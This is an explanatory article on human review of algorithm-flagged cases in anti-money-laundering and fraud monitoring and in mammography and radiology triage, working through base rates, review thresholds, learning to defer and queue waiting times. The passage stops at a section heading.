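# Human review of cases flagged by algorithms in banking and medical imaging

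## What flag-and-review work is, and why most flags are wrong

In flag-and-review work, software goes through a very large number of cases and flags a small share of them for people, called reviewers, to judge. Banks work this way when they search customers' payments for signs of money laundering or fraud. They call this task transaction monitoring, and they call a flag an alert. Hospitals do it with medical images, above all mammograms, the X-rays that screening programmes use to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. In both places, reviewers are scarce and the thing they are looking for is rare.

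Both uses date back at least to the 1990s. By the middle of that decade, Chase Manhattan ran a program that added up cash transactions made on the same business day. About 65% of the bank's criminal referrals came from investigating accounts on the program's lists, according to *Technologies for Detecting Money Laundering* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on an image, for mammograms in 1998. Ten years later, American radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, though studies of its effect on accuracy had begun to show disappointing results.

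### One alert and one mammogram

A customer of an American bank deposits $9,400 in cash on a Monday, $9,200 that Thursday and $9,600 the week after. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people with criminal cash often split their deposits to stay under that limit, a practice called structuring. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes filters for detecting it. One lists cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another picks up deposits of around $3,000 that total about $30,000 over 15 days. The customer's three deposits match the first filter, so the software raises an alert. More elaborate systems combine many rules, or compare customers with their own past behavior and with similar customers, but they also produce a list of cases for someone to review.

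An analyst now opens the customer's file and account history, and perhaps searches the news. Many lawful events can trigger an alert, including property deals, inheritances and gifts, which FFIEC mentions. If the customer turns out to run a busy takeaway, the analyst may close the alert and note the reason. If nothing explains the deposits, the analyst recommends a suspicious activity report, which a bank must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. One person or a committee then makes the final decision on whether to file it. The bank does not have to prove the crime. In law, the alert is only a reason to investigate, and the filing deadline, normally 30 days, runs from when a person concludes that the activity is suspicious rather than from the alert.

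In breast screening, software such as Transpara marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and gives the images raw scores between 0 and 98, then converts the highest score into a grade from 1 to 10. Its makers have set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall in each grade, as *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains. Swedish clinics usually use double reading, in which two radiologists judge every scan. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial whose latest results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, two radiologists read scans graded 10. One radiologist read scans graded 1 to 9, and the software could highlight suspicious areas for the readers, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

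If the radiologists share the suspicion, the woman comes back for more tests. In Germany's national programme, these can include ultrasound, magnified views or an MRI scan (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). A score of 10 only places her in the top tenth. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and all 6 score 10, then 94 of the 100 women who score 10 do not have it.

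### Why most flags are wrong

The same arithmetic applies to bank alerts. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are used to launder money. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that really are what the system looks for, is therefore 0.05%. The software scores each account and flags every account that scores above a chosen cut-off, called the threshold.

At this threshold the software catches 400 of the 500 launderers, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 80%. It also flags 1% of the honest accounts, so its specificity, the share of honest accounts it leaves alone, is 99%. But 1% of the 999,500 honest accounts is 9,995 accounts. The bank now has 10,395 flags, of which 400 are right. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 3.8%.

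So the software is right about 99% of honest customers and wrong in 96% of its flags. There is no contradiction, because specificity is a share of the honest accounts and positive predictive value is a share of the flags. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Catching more launderers would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even with perfect sensitivity, there would be 500 right flags and the same 9,995 wrong ones, so 4.8% would be right. For half the flags to be right at the original sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.04%. The rarity of the target matters most. OTA cites an industry estimate that 10% of health insurance claims contain some element of fraud. On a million such claims, software with the same error rates would raise 80,000 right flags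 and 9,000 wrong ones, so nine in ten flags would be right.

OTA did a similar calculation for wire transfers in 1995 and estimated that about 0.05% of them involved laundering. It compared up to $300 billion laundered worldwide each year with some $500 trillion moving through US wire systems, and called the estimate highly uncertain. Among 40,000 transfers, a program that classified 95% correctly would catch 19 of the 20 illicit ones and wrongly flag 1,999 lawful ones. At 99% accuracy, it would catch all 20 but still flag 400 lawful transfers. In *Conclusions and Policy Options*, OTA judged that automated screening of wire transfers alone would probably not be effective, and warned that disproving false positives would use up scarce resources. Published estimates of the share of real bank alerts that are false run as high as 95 to 98%.

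Breast screening has a higher base rate than the bank example, but a similar share of its flags are right. If software with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity is run on 100,000 mammograms, including 600 with cancer (illustrative numbers again), it raises 540 right flags and 7,952 wrong ones, so 6.4% are right. Cancer is twelve times as common here as laundering was in the bank, but the software wrongly flags 8% of harmless cases, compared with 1% at the bank.

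The assumed base rate is realistic. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran commercial software over the images from just over a million Norwegian screening examinations done between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations at screening. Another 1.8 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due (the study also counted a few found after a false alarm). The researchers tried several thresholds, so their counts also show what happens when a programme flags fewer cases. The last column below is the number of cancers divided by the number of flags.

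| Share of examinations flagged | Cancers among them | Share of all 7,789 cancers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,238 | 80.1% | 6% |
| 3% | 5,215 | 67.0% | 17% |
| 2% | 4,813 | 61.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 3,942 | 50.6% | 39% |

With a stricter threshold, a larger share of flags are right, but the software misses more cancers. Even at the strictest setting, where it misses about half of the cancers, most flags are wrong. The table slightly favours the software because it counts a flag as right if the woman's cancer was found up to two years later, and some of those tumours may not have been visible on the images.

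### What a reviewer can and cannot repair

A bank's reviewers check the 10,395 alerts before any go to the authorities. Suppose the reviewers recognise 70% of the real launderers among those flagged and wrongly report 5% of the others.

| | Launderers | Honest accounts | Share that are launderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 500 | 999,500 | 0.05% |
| Accounts with a flag | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% |
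| Accounts the bank reports | 280 | about 500 | about 36% |

Reviewers are worth having because they cleared about 9,500 honest customers, and a report is roughly nine times as likely as a flag to be right. The bank still missed 220 launderers. Reviewers saw and dismissed 120 of them, and nobody saw the other 100.

The overall result follows a simple rule. When people review only flagged cases, a launderer ends up in a report only if the software flags the account and a reviewer then recognises it. The chance of both is the chance of a flag, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises a real case that has a flag:

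sensitivity of the whole = software's sensitivity × reviewer's sensitivity on flagged cases

Here that is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, or 280 of 500. False positive rates multiply in the same way. The algorithm flags 1% of honest accounts and reviewers report 5% of those, so 0.05% of honest accounts are reported. Review after a flag removes many wrong names from the list and some right ones, but it cannot add any.

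The software's sensitivity therefore limits the share of real cases the bank can catch through review. Even perfect reviewers would raise that share only from 56% to 80%. FFIEC gives the example of a bank that finds its structuring filter reacts only to cash above $10,000 in a day. That filter would never have sent the customer with the $9,400 deposit to an analyst. Examiners expect a bank to document its decisions not to file, so a supervisor can reopen the 120 dismissed cases, but there are no case files for the 100 that were never flagged. Some of those may still surface through tellers or police inquiries, which the product rule leaves out because it covers only cases that arrive through the software.

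The second number in the rule is easy to get wrong because a reviewer's sensitivity on flagged cases may differ a good deal from the same person's sensitivity on all cases. Hovda and colleagues used the Norwegian data to work out what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 70% of examinations that the software scored lowest. Those examinations held 732 of the 7,789 cancers, so the other 90.6% would still have gone to the radiologists. The radiologists, reading every examination twice, had found 76.7% of all cancers if every interval cancer counts as a miss. Multiplying 90.6% by 76.7% gives about 69%, which would be a serious loss, but this calculation uses the radiologists' sensitivity on all cases instead of flagged cases.

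The study's own estimate is 75.3%. Among the examinations the software passed on, the radiologists had found about 83% of the cancers, which is the figure to use in the rule. Of the 732 cancers in the unread pile, 625 were interval cancers that the radiologists had not found anyway. Software and people tended to miss the same tumours, so dropping 70% of the examinations would have missed 107 cancers that the radiologists had found. This assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining 30% as they did when they read everything, which may not hold because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement or the evidence.

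### Whether, how soon, and where

The product rule applies only when a flag determines whether a person looks at a case. Bank alerts mostly work this way, and some researchers would like breast screening to work this way too. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal in which software reads every scan first and only high-risk scans go to a radiologist. In a retrospective test on 30,724 examinations, this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

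Other programmes have a person read every scan and use the flag to add another reading. In MASAI, flagged scans went to a second reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall the woman but the software flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious region marked. When the software missed a cancer, the woman was no worse off than in ordinary practice, because people had already read her scan in the usual way. The software's false positives did take up senior readers' time.

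A flag can also determine how soon a person looks at a case. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for this, triage and notification software, which moves urgent images up for review and gives the reader no other information from its analysis. A person still reviews every image, but a case the software fails to flag waits longer than it should, which can be harmful if the condition is urgent.

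The remaining use is to show where on an image to look, as computer-aided detection does. With ImageChecker, which the FDA (1998) approved for mammograms, the radiologist first read the images as usual, then switched on the markers and went back to the marked spots. In the manufacturer's studies, detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The FDA noted that radiologists had overlooked visible signs in about half of missed cancers, while the other half had looked benign. Markers plainly help radiologists notice signs they would otherwise overlook, but it is less clear what they do for a radiologist who has already seen the spot and judged it harmless.

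Cancer is also rare, so most of the marks these programs make are false. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that commercial programs averaged between one and two false marks per case. It gives this as the likely reason large registry studies found no significant gain in accuracy after clinics adopted the programs. In one early study, cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

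## How an algorithm decides which cases a person sees

Software scores each case before flagging any, and the bank or hospital then decides which scores send a case to a human reviewer and what happens to the rest. Choosing these thresholds gets less attention than building the score, but it largely determines whether human review helps.

### Where the scores come from

Hand-written rules, such as the filters for structured cash deposits, give the simplest score, because a case either matches or does not. An analyst can see why an alert fired, and a bank can write a rule before it has caught any offenders. But every match gets the same score, so analysts can't use it to tell which alerts are more promising.

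A model trained on past cases produces a number instead of a yes or no. To train it, the bank describes each past transaction by features such as the amount, the time of day and the age of the receiving account, and labels it with the outcome. A common method, gradient boosting, then builds dozens or hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) explains that money laundering labels usually record whether a transaction looked suspicious. The model therefore learns to predict suspicion, which is not quite the same as crime. Fraud labels are more reliable because victims complain, but Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that they often arrive late, through disputes and investigations.

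Banks can also use a model to sort the alerts their rules generate. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that removed a third of a rule-based system's false positives and kept 98.8% of its true positives. That is a good trade-off, but because such a model sees only the cases the rules have flagged, it can discard real cases and can't find any the rules missed.

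Models also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with crime. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) trained a model on PaySim, a simulated set of 6.4 million mobile payments, and at first got almost perfect results. Because of a quirk in the simulator, the sender's balance changed by almost exactly the payment amount in 99% of frauds but only 21% of legitimate payments. Sharma removed the balance fields before continuing.

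Some crime shows only in the pattern of payments between accounts. To detect it, a bank can add network features, such as the number of different senders who pay into an account, or train a graph neural network, which combines information about each account with information about its neighbours. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In Sharma's test, network features brought no overall gain, but the model that used them caught every transaction in a planted fraud ring, while the plain model missed about a quarter. Shahbazi and colleagues used synthetic data from IBM in which 0.10% of transactions were illicit. Averaged over all thresholds, roughly 65% of their network model's flags were right, against 38% for gradient boosting. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the data. IBM's set contains laundering schemes shaped like loops and fans, whereas most senders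 in PaySim appear only once, which leaves little network to analyse. Neither simulator can show how much real laundering has such a shape.

Image models score a whole scan, a suspicious region or both, and these scores can be mistaken for percentages. One commercial program, ProFound AI, gives each mammogram a case score from 0 to 100, which reflects the program's confidence that cancer is present now, compared with its training images. A case score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of cancer. A separate risk score does estimate the chance of a cancer diagnosis within two years, and 1.6% counts as high, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

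A clinic can convert a score into a probability by counting how many past patients with similar scores had the disease. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports such counts for a program that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. In the reference group, radiologists found 0.6, 10.4 and 136 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the three categories. Among women who had had breast surgery, the elevated category yielded only 48.5 per 1,000. Because the same category meant a much lower chance of cancer for these women, one threshold cannot suit both groups.

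### Approve, review or block

A bank that checks a payment before the money leaves can approve it, hold it for a reviewer, or block it outright. Two thresholds on the algorithm's score separate these actions. The bank approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. To find the right thresholds, the bank needs to work out what each action costs.

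Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Suppose the bank loses L = $2,000 if a fraud passes, that blocking a good payment costs W = $50 in lost business and annoyance, and that a review costs c = $5. On average, then:

- approving costs pL = 2,000p
- blocking costs (1 − p)W = 50(1 − p)
- a review by someone who never errs costs c = 5

Reviewing a case is better than approving it when 5 < 2,000p, that is, when p is above 0.25%. Reviewing is better than blocking when 5 < 50(1 − p), that is, when p is below 90%. A perfect reviewer should therefore see every case where p is between 0.25% and 90%.

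Now suppose the reviewer stops only 70% of frauds and wrongly refuses 3% of good payments. The bank still pays for the review, and it also pays for the 30% of frauds that get through and for the good payments refused:

cost of review = c + 0.3pL + 0.03(1 − p)W = 5 + 600p + 1.5(1 − p) = 6.5 + 598.5p

Review is now better than approval when 6.5 + 598.5p < 2,000p, so p must exceed 6.5 ÷ 1,401.5, or 0.46%. It is better than blocking when 6.5 + 598.5p < 50 − 50p, so p must be below 43.5 ÷ 648.5, or 6.7%. The lower threshold has barely changed, but the upper one has fallen from 90% to 6.7%.

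| Chance of fraud | Approve | Block | Perfect review | Fallible review | Best choice with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 | $50 | $5 | $7 | Approve |
| 1% | $20 | $50 | $5 | $12 | Review |
| 5% | $100 | $48 | $5 | $36 | Review |
| 10% | $200 | $45 | $5 | $66 | Block |
| 50% | $1,000 | $25 | $5 | $306 | Block |

In the last row, a payment has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, which is the greatest possible uncertainty, yet sending it to this reviewer costs twelve times as much as blocking it. The bank therefore has good reason to block the payment without review, even though it does not know whether the payment is fraudulent. This goes against the common intuition that software should handle the clear cases and people the uncertain ones.

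Adding a person to a process can make it worse, even if that person is right most of the time. At these costs, a reviewer is not worth using on any payment unless their catch rate exceeds their wrong-refusal rate by at least about 10 percentage points. Better reviews would raise the upper threshold much more than cheaper ones. Free reviews would raise it only to 7.5%, while a reviewer who stopped 95% of frauds, with the same 3% of wrong refusals, would raise it to 29%.

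The thresholds also depend on the size of the payment. If only $100 is at stake, the same reviewer is worth using for scores between about 9% and 55%. When staff are short, every review takes time from another case, which has the same effect as a higher review cost. In the earlier example, raising the cost to $20 per review narrows the range to between 1.5% and 4.4%. The payments most worth reviewing are those with scores near 2.4%, where approving and blocking cost the same and a second opinion saves the most, rather than those with the highest scores.

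These assumptions are rough. Reviewers will not catch the same share of frauds at every score, and a customer whose rent payment bounces may cost the bank far more than $50. Where the bank cannot block anything, as when it looks for money laundering in payments that have already gone through, only the lower threshold applies.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) also found a loss from routing everything through a person, in a simulation of cyber defence. The software alone detected 98.4% of attacks. When an analyst who recognised 90% of real attacks checked every alert, false alarms almost vanished, but overall detection fell to 88.5%, as the product rule predicts.

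### What tests of the policy have found

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, suits the three-way policy because nobody can reverse a payment once it settles. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the system. The researchers found no public data on how well reviewers perform, so they assumed that analysts stop 85% of frauds in which a thief has taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which a swindler has talked the customer into paying, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of good payments. At the costs used above, review would be worthwhile up to a fraud probability of 12.5% for takeovers, but only up to 4.6% for swindles.

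In the simulation, a policy that could only send payments to reviewers stopped 32% of the money that victims were about to lose. A policy that also blocked the highest-scoring payments outright stopped 57%, mainly because reviewers did not have to check those payments. This advantage disappeared when the researchers halved the number of reviewers, because most held payments then went through before anyone looked at them.

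Automatic blocking also needs a good score. When Zeimarani and colleagues added heavy noise to their score, so many payments reached the maximum score that the policy blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days. Fraud losses and harm to customers together came to nearly eight times the money originally at risk, so doing nothing would have been much cheaper.

Deng tested the three-way policy on real records of online purchases, card payments and blockchain transactions, training on earlier data and testing on later data. Software could decide cases in a range of scores only if random audits had found few enough errors in that range. On average, it decided 84% of the online purchases, 67% of the card payments and 81% of the blockchain transactions. Nearly all of these decisions were approvals. Deng allowed automatic blocking only where the audits indicated that at most 5% of blocked payments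 would be legitimate, and neither the online purchases nor the card payments ever met that standard.

A 5% limit is very strict by the cost calculation. A bank that faced the other costs above and blocked only payments at least 95% likely to be fraudulent would be treating each wrongly blocked payment as a loss of nearly $12,000. Banks may have reasons for such caution, since customers and regulators notice a refused payment more than a missed fraud, but they should know the dollar figure it implies.

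The number of cases left for people to review depended on the quality of the algorithm's score. When Deng replaced gradient boosting with a simpler model, the share of online purchases decided automatically fell from 84% to 36%. Counting cases can understate losses. Among the card payments that the software approved, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions.

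Breast screening has a version of the same policy. *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, in The ASCO Post, describes a Dutch study in which software estimated the chance of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman, and two radiologists read the remaining cases. The researchers applied this policy to 41,469 old examinations, with 332 cancers found at screening. Radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, and detection and recall rates stayed close to those of ordinary double reading, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. The policy would have missed only one cancer found at screening, which Healthcare in Europe shows. These results are encouraging, but they come from old examinations, so no woman was actually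 cleared by the software alone. An automatic decision also has milder consequences here than in a bank, because a recalled woman gets further tests.

Other clinics start from the number of cases they can handle. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) describes a clinic that flagged the top 10% of risk scores because it expected to have room for that many women. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that it is unclear how a clinic should choose the score below which no radiologist reads the scan. Setting the threshold by capacity is workable, but it doesn't establish whether the next woman on the list should also have been seen.

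### Learning to defer

The cost calculation uses the same fixed error rates for every reviewer, but an analyst may be good at spotting stolen accounts and poor at spotting scams. A method called learning to defer trains a model together with a rule for sending a case to a person when that person is likely to do better on it than the model.

The idea grew out of older work, going back to the 1950s, on classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. David Madras and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model's doubt is a poor reason to hand over a case if the person will do no better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard formulation. For a case x with true answer y, the model answers h(x) and the person answers m. The rule r(x) equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. Training tries to minimise

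loss = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(m ≠ y)]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. Each mistake counts as one point, whether the model makes it on a case it kept or the person makes it on a case handed over. The best possible rule is therefore to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on it.

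Computers cannot easily minimise a count of mistakes, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a smoother measure to minimise instead, which leads to the same best rule. The model treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. Training raises the score of the true answer in every case, and raises the score of "hand over" only in cases that the person got right. The system then chooses the option with the highest score, and a person sees the case if that option is "hand over".

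Counting all mistakes equally is a serious weakness when the target is rare. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If the model calls it legitimate, it will be right 99% of the time, while the fallible reviewer from the cost example would be right only 96.7% of the time. The standard rule therefore doesn't send the payment to the reviewer. But review would cut the expected cost from $20 to $12, as the table shows, because a missed fraud costs forty times as much as a wrongly refused payment.

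*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) builds costs into the method and addresses two further obstacles, one of which is the data needed for training. To learn which reviewers are good at which cases, the system needs their judgements on cases where the truth is known. Earlier methods for teams required every reviewer to have judged every training case, but in a bank usually only one analyst handles each alert. Alves and colleagues trained a single model of the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, so that one judgement per case was enough.

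The other obstacle is staffing. If one analyst is better than all the others, the standard rule sends that analyst every case. Alves and colleagues instead assign a whole batch at once to minimize total cost within each person's workload limit. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of being right on one case and 80% on another, while Ben has 85% and 50%, and each has time for one. Giving Ana the case she is best at produces an expected 1.40 right answers, and swapping the cases raises that to 1.65. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, the method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

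Training the model and the handover rule together can also leave the model weak on the cases the rule normally passes to people. If half the team is off sick, the model then has to decide the cases it is worst at. Alves and colleagues trained the two separately for this reason.

Reviewers' performance also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% later the same morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who tire as their workload grows and limits the total number of cases handed to them. Mou and colleagues track whether a reviewer's recent answers were right and hand over fewer cases when accuracy drops. Both methods beat the standard one in simulation. Tracking recent answers would be hard in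 screening, though, because it can take up to two years for an interval cancer to show that a radiologist was wrong, which is too late to adjust for fatigue that morning.

### Trying it on real readings

Most of this research uses simulated people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on actual radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The software alone was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists on 91.9%. Standard learning to defer, which chooses between the two, also reached 92.0%, no better than the software alone.

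The researchers then added a third option, handing the case to a radiologist along with the software's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a person. This large gain provides little evidence about matching cases to individual reviewers, because different radiologists had read different images and the researchers had to pool them into one average reader. The best version relied mainly on the name of the finding in question and did not use the images, which suggests that a simple list of findings on which to consult a radiologist might do nearly as well.

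Evidence from banking is more limited. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) uses real fraud records, but its "experts" are three other models, each with a fee for its use. Alves and colleagues simulated their analysts because they found no large public dataset in which several people had judged the same cases. These tests do not show how much the method would save with a real fraud team.

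### When the rule changes the reviewer

Learning to defer assumes that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases arrive with it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, August 2026) challenges this assumption. The researchers first ran three deferral methods on four datasets to see what kind of cases people would receive. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over a tenth of all cases, these included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. On the other datasets, the researchers made one class artificially rare in training, and it then made up a much larger share of the cases handed over. Among galaxy images, for example, that share rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with the third.

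Pesenti and colleagues call this imbalance a bias, though in screening it is partly intended, since people should see more of the rare and dangerous cases. To test how people handle an unbalanced queue, the researchers ran an experiment with 226 online participants. Each sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, without being told whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth images, and one saw 90% non-smooth images.

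People classifying images of galaxies were less accurate on whichever type was more common in their queue. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when nearly all the images were smooth, 72% when the split was even and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. Earlier research on visual search, including mammography, had found the opposite, that people tend to miss rare targets. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the groups with an uneven mix, the longer the run had been, the more often people were wrong when they switched to the other answer. This explanation is tentative because it came from a follow-up analysis.

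The result may not carry over to banks or hospitals. The participants were amateurs who had no reason to expect a lopsided queue, whereas an analyst who reviews alerts soon learns that most are false. Still, the experiment exposes a problem with fitting a handover rule to people's past accuracy, because the rule changes the mix of cases they see and their accuracy may then change with it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that their queue may be lopsided, or building the effect into the model, but they have not yet tested either.

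## How flagged cases are queued, and who waits longer

In many hospitals a radiologist reads every scan, and a flag affects only how soon each one is read. Flagging doesn't give radiologists more time to read, so moving one scan up the queue makes others wait longer. How much longer depends mainly on how busy the radiologists are.

### A queue with one reader

Suppose that one radiologist receives 9 scans an hour on average, at random moments, and can read 10 an hour. The average reading takes six minutes, though some take far longer. The radiologist can keep up, but scans arrive in bunches, and with room for only one extra scan an hour, each bunch takes a long time to clear. If λ is the number of scans arriving per hour, μ the number the radiologist can read and ρ = λ ÷ μ the share of time spent reading, the average wait before a reading starts is

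wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ) = 0.9 ÷ (10 − 9) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes

Now software flags 20% of the scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand and then always takes a flagged one if there is one. A new flagged scan has to wait for the rest of the current reading, which averages R = 5.4 minutes (six minutes, but only 90% of the time). It also waits for the flagged scans already in line. Flagged scans take up ρ₁ = 18% of the radiologist's time, and the work waiting in them averages 18% of the flagged wait. This gives

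flagged wait = R + ρ₁ × flagged wait = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁) = 5.4 ÷ 0.82 = 6.6 minutes

An unflagged scan waits for everything already in line, and then for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it:

unflagged wait = R ÷ ((1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ)) = 5.4 ÷ (0.82 × 0.1) = 66 minutes

Each flagged patient waits about 47 minutes less, and each unflagged patient waits about 12 minutes longer. There are four unflagged patients for every flagged one, so the overall average wait is still 54 minutes. That average stays the same however the flags are used, as long as flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average.

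| Share of scans flagged | Flagged scans wait | Unflagged scans wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 20% | 6.6 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 50% | 9.8 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 193 minutes |

If only 2% of patients are urgent, software that flags 20% to be sure of catching them makes the urgent patients wait about one minute longer than they would with perfect flags. The unflagged patients bear most of the delay from false flags, which a hospital should consider when it sets the threshold.

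Flagging makes little difference to waits in a quiet department. If 5 scans arrive an hour instead of 9, the average wait is 6 minutes. Flagging a fifth of them cuts the wait for those scans to 3.3 minutes and raises it to 6.7 for the rest. Extra capacity shortens the wait for both groups. If the radiologist in the busy department could read 11 scans an hour instead of 10, the average wait would fall from 54 minutes to 25.

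### Urgent scans without a flag

An urgent scan that the software misses now waits 66 minutes instead of 54. If the software catches 90% of urgent scans, their average wait still falls to 12.5 minutes, so a hospital that tracks only the average will see a large improvement and miss the harm, which shows up in the longest waits. The average wait for urgent scans improves whenever the software's sensitivity is higher than the share of all scans it flags. When it flags 20% of scans, almost any program would meet this condition.

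Waits on real lists can be much longer than in the example, because new scans may go ahead of a low-ranked one all night. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the workflow of a university hospital and warned that urgent X-rays the software missed could wait dangerously long at the end of the list, so they tested a limit on how long any X-ray could wait. For collapsed lungs, the longest time to a finished report was 979 minutes (over 16 hours) with the limit and as much as 1,293 without it. The limit shortened the longest waits for missed cases while keeping most of the benefit for flagged ones.

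AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes one such miss. The software ranked a patient's X-ray as normal although consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, was hidden behind the heart. When placing a new X-ray in the queue, the system also factored in how long the others had been waiting, so a low-ranked X-ray did not necessarily stay at the back.

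### What happened in working hospitals

Triage software can reorder the radiologist's list or just send a notification. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies. Software that reordered the list cut the time until the report was finished by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only sent a notification. The average saving was 20.5 minutes for strokes, 12.3 for clots in the lungs and 4.3 for bleeding in the skull.

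Comparing waits across studies could mislead, because the hospitals that reordered their lists may have differed in other ways from those that used notifications. Researchers at a Dallas medical centre offer some reassurance, having tried both methods there on head scans flagged for bleeding. Pop-up notices had no effect on waits, while reordering shortened them considerably, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*. A plausible reason is that a radiologist has to stop and act on a notice but can take the next scan on a reordered list as usual.

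Batra and colleagues compared 1,166 scans for lung clots from before a hospital began reordering its list with 1,335 from after (AuntMinnie, *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times*). For scans that showed a clot, average turnaround fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Almost all of that saving came from time in the queue, which fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while reading time barely changed, from 26.5 to 26.3 (Medical Xpress, 2023). During regular hours, only scans ordered as routine waited less, presumably because urgent scans were already near the front.

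These figures cover only patients with clots, so they don't measure how much longer the others waited. Changes in staffing or demand can also affect a before-and-after comparison. Rothenberg and colleagues, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, got less favourable results with software for the same condition. Patients waited less, but report turnaround did not improve and radiologists missed as many clots as before, according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*. The researchers recommended that future studies build the software into the worklist, which suggests that theirs had not fully done so.

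Queueing theory predicts differences like these. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared actual time savings for lung-clot scans with those predicted by a computational model of the queue. The savings varied with the way radiologists worked, and the model predicted them well. A hospital can therefore estimate its likely time savings from its own workload before it buys the software, rather than rely on another hospital's percentage.

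### A chest X-ray study with two changes at once

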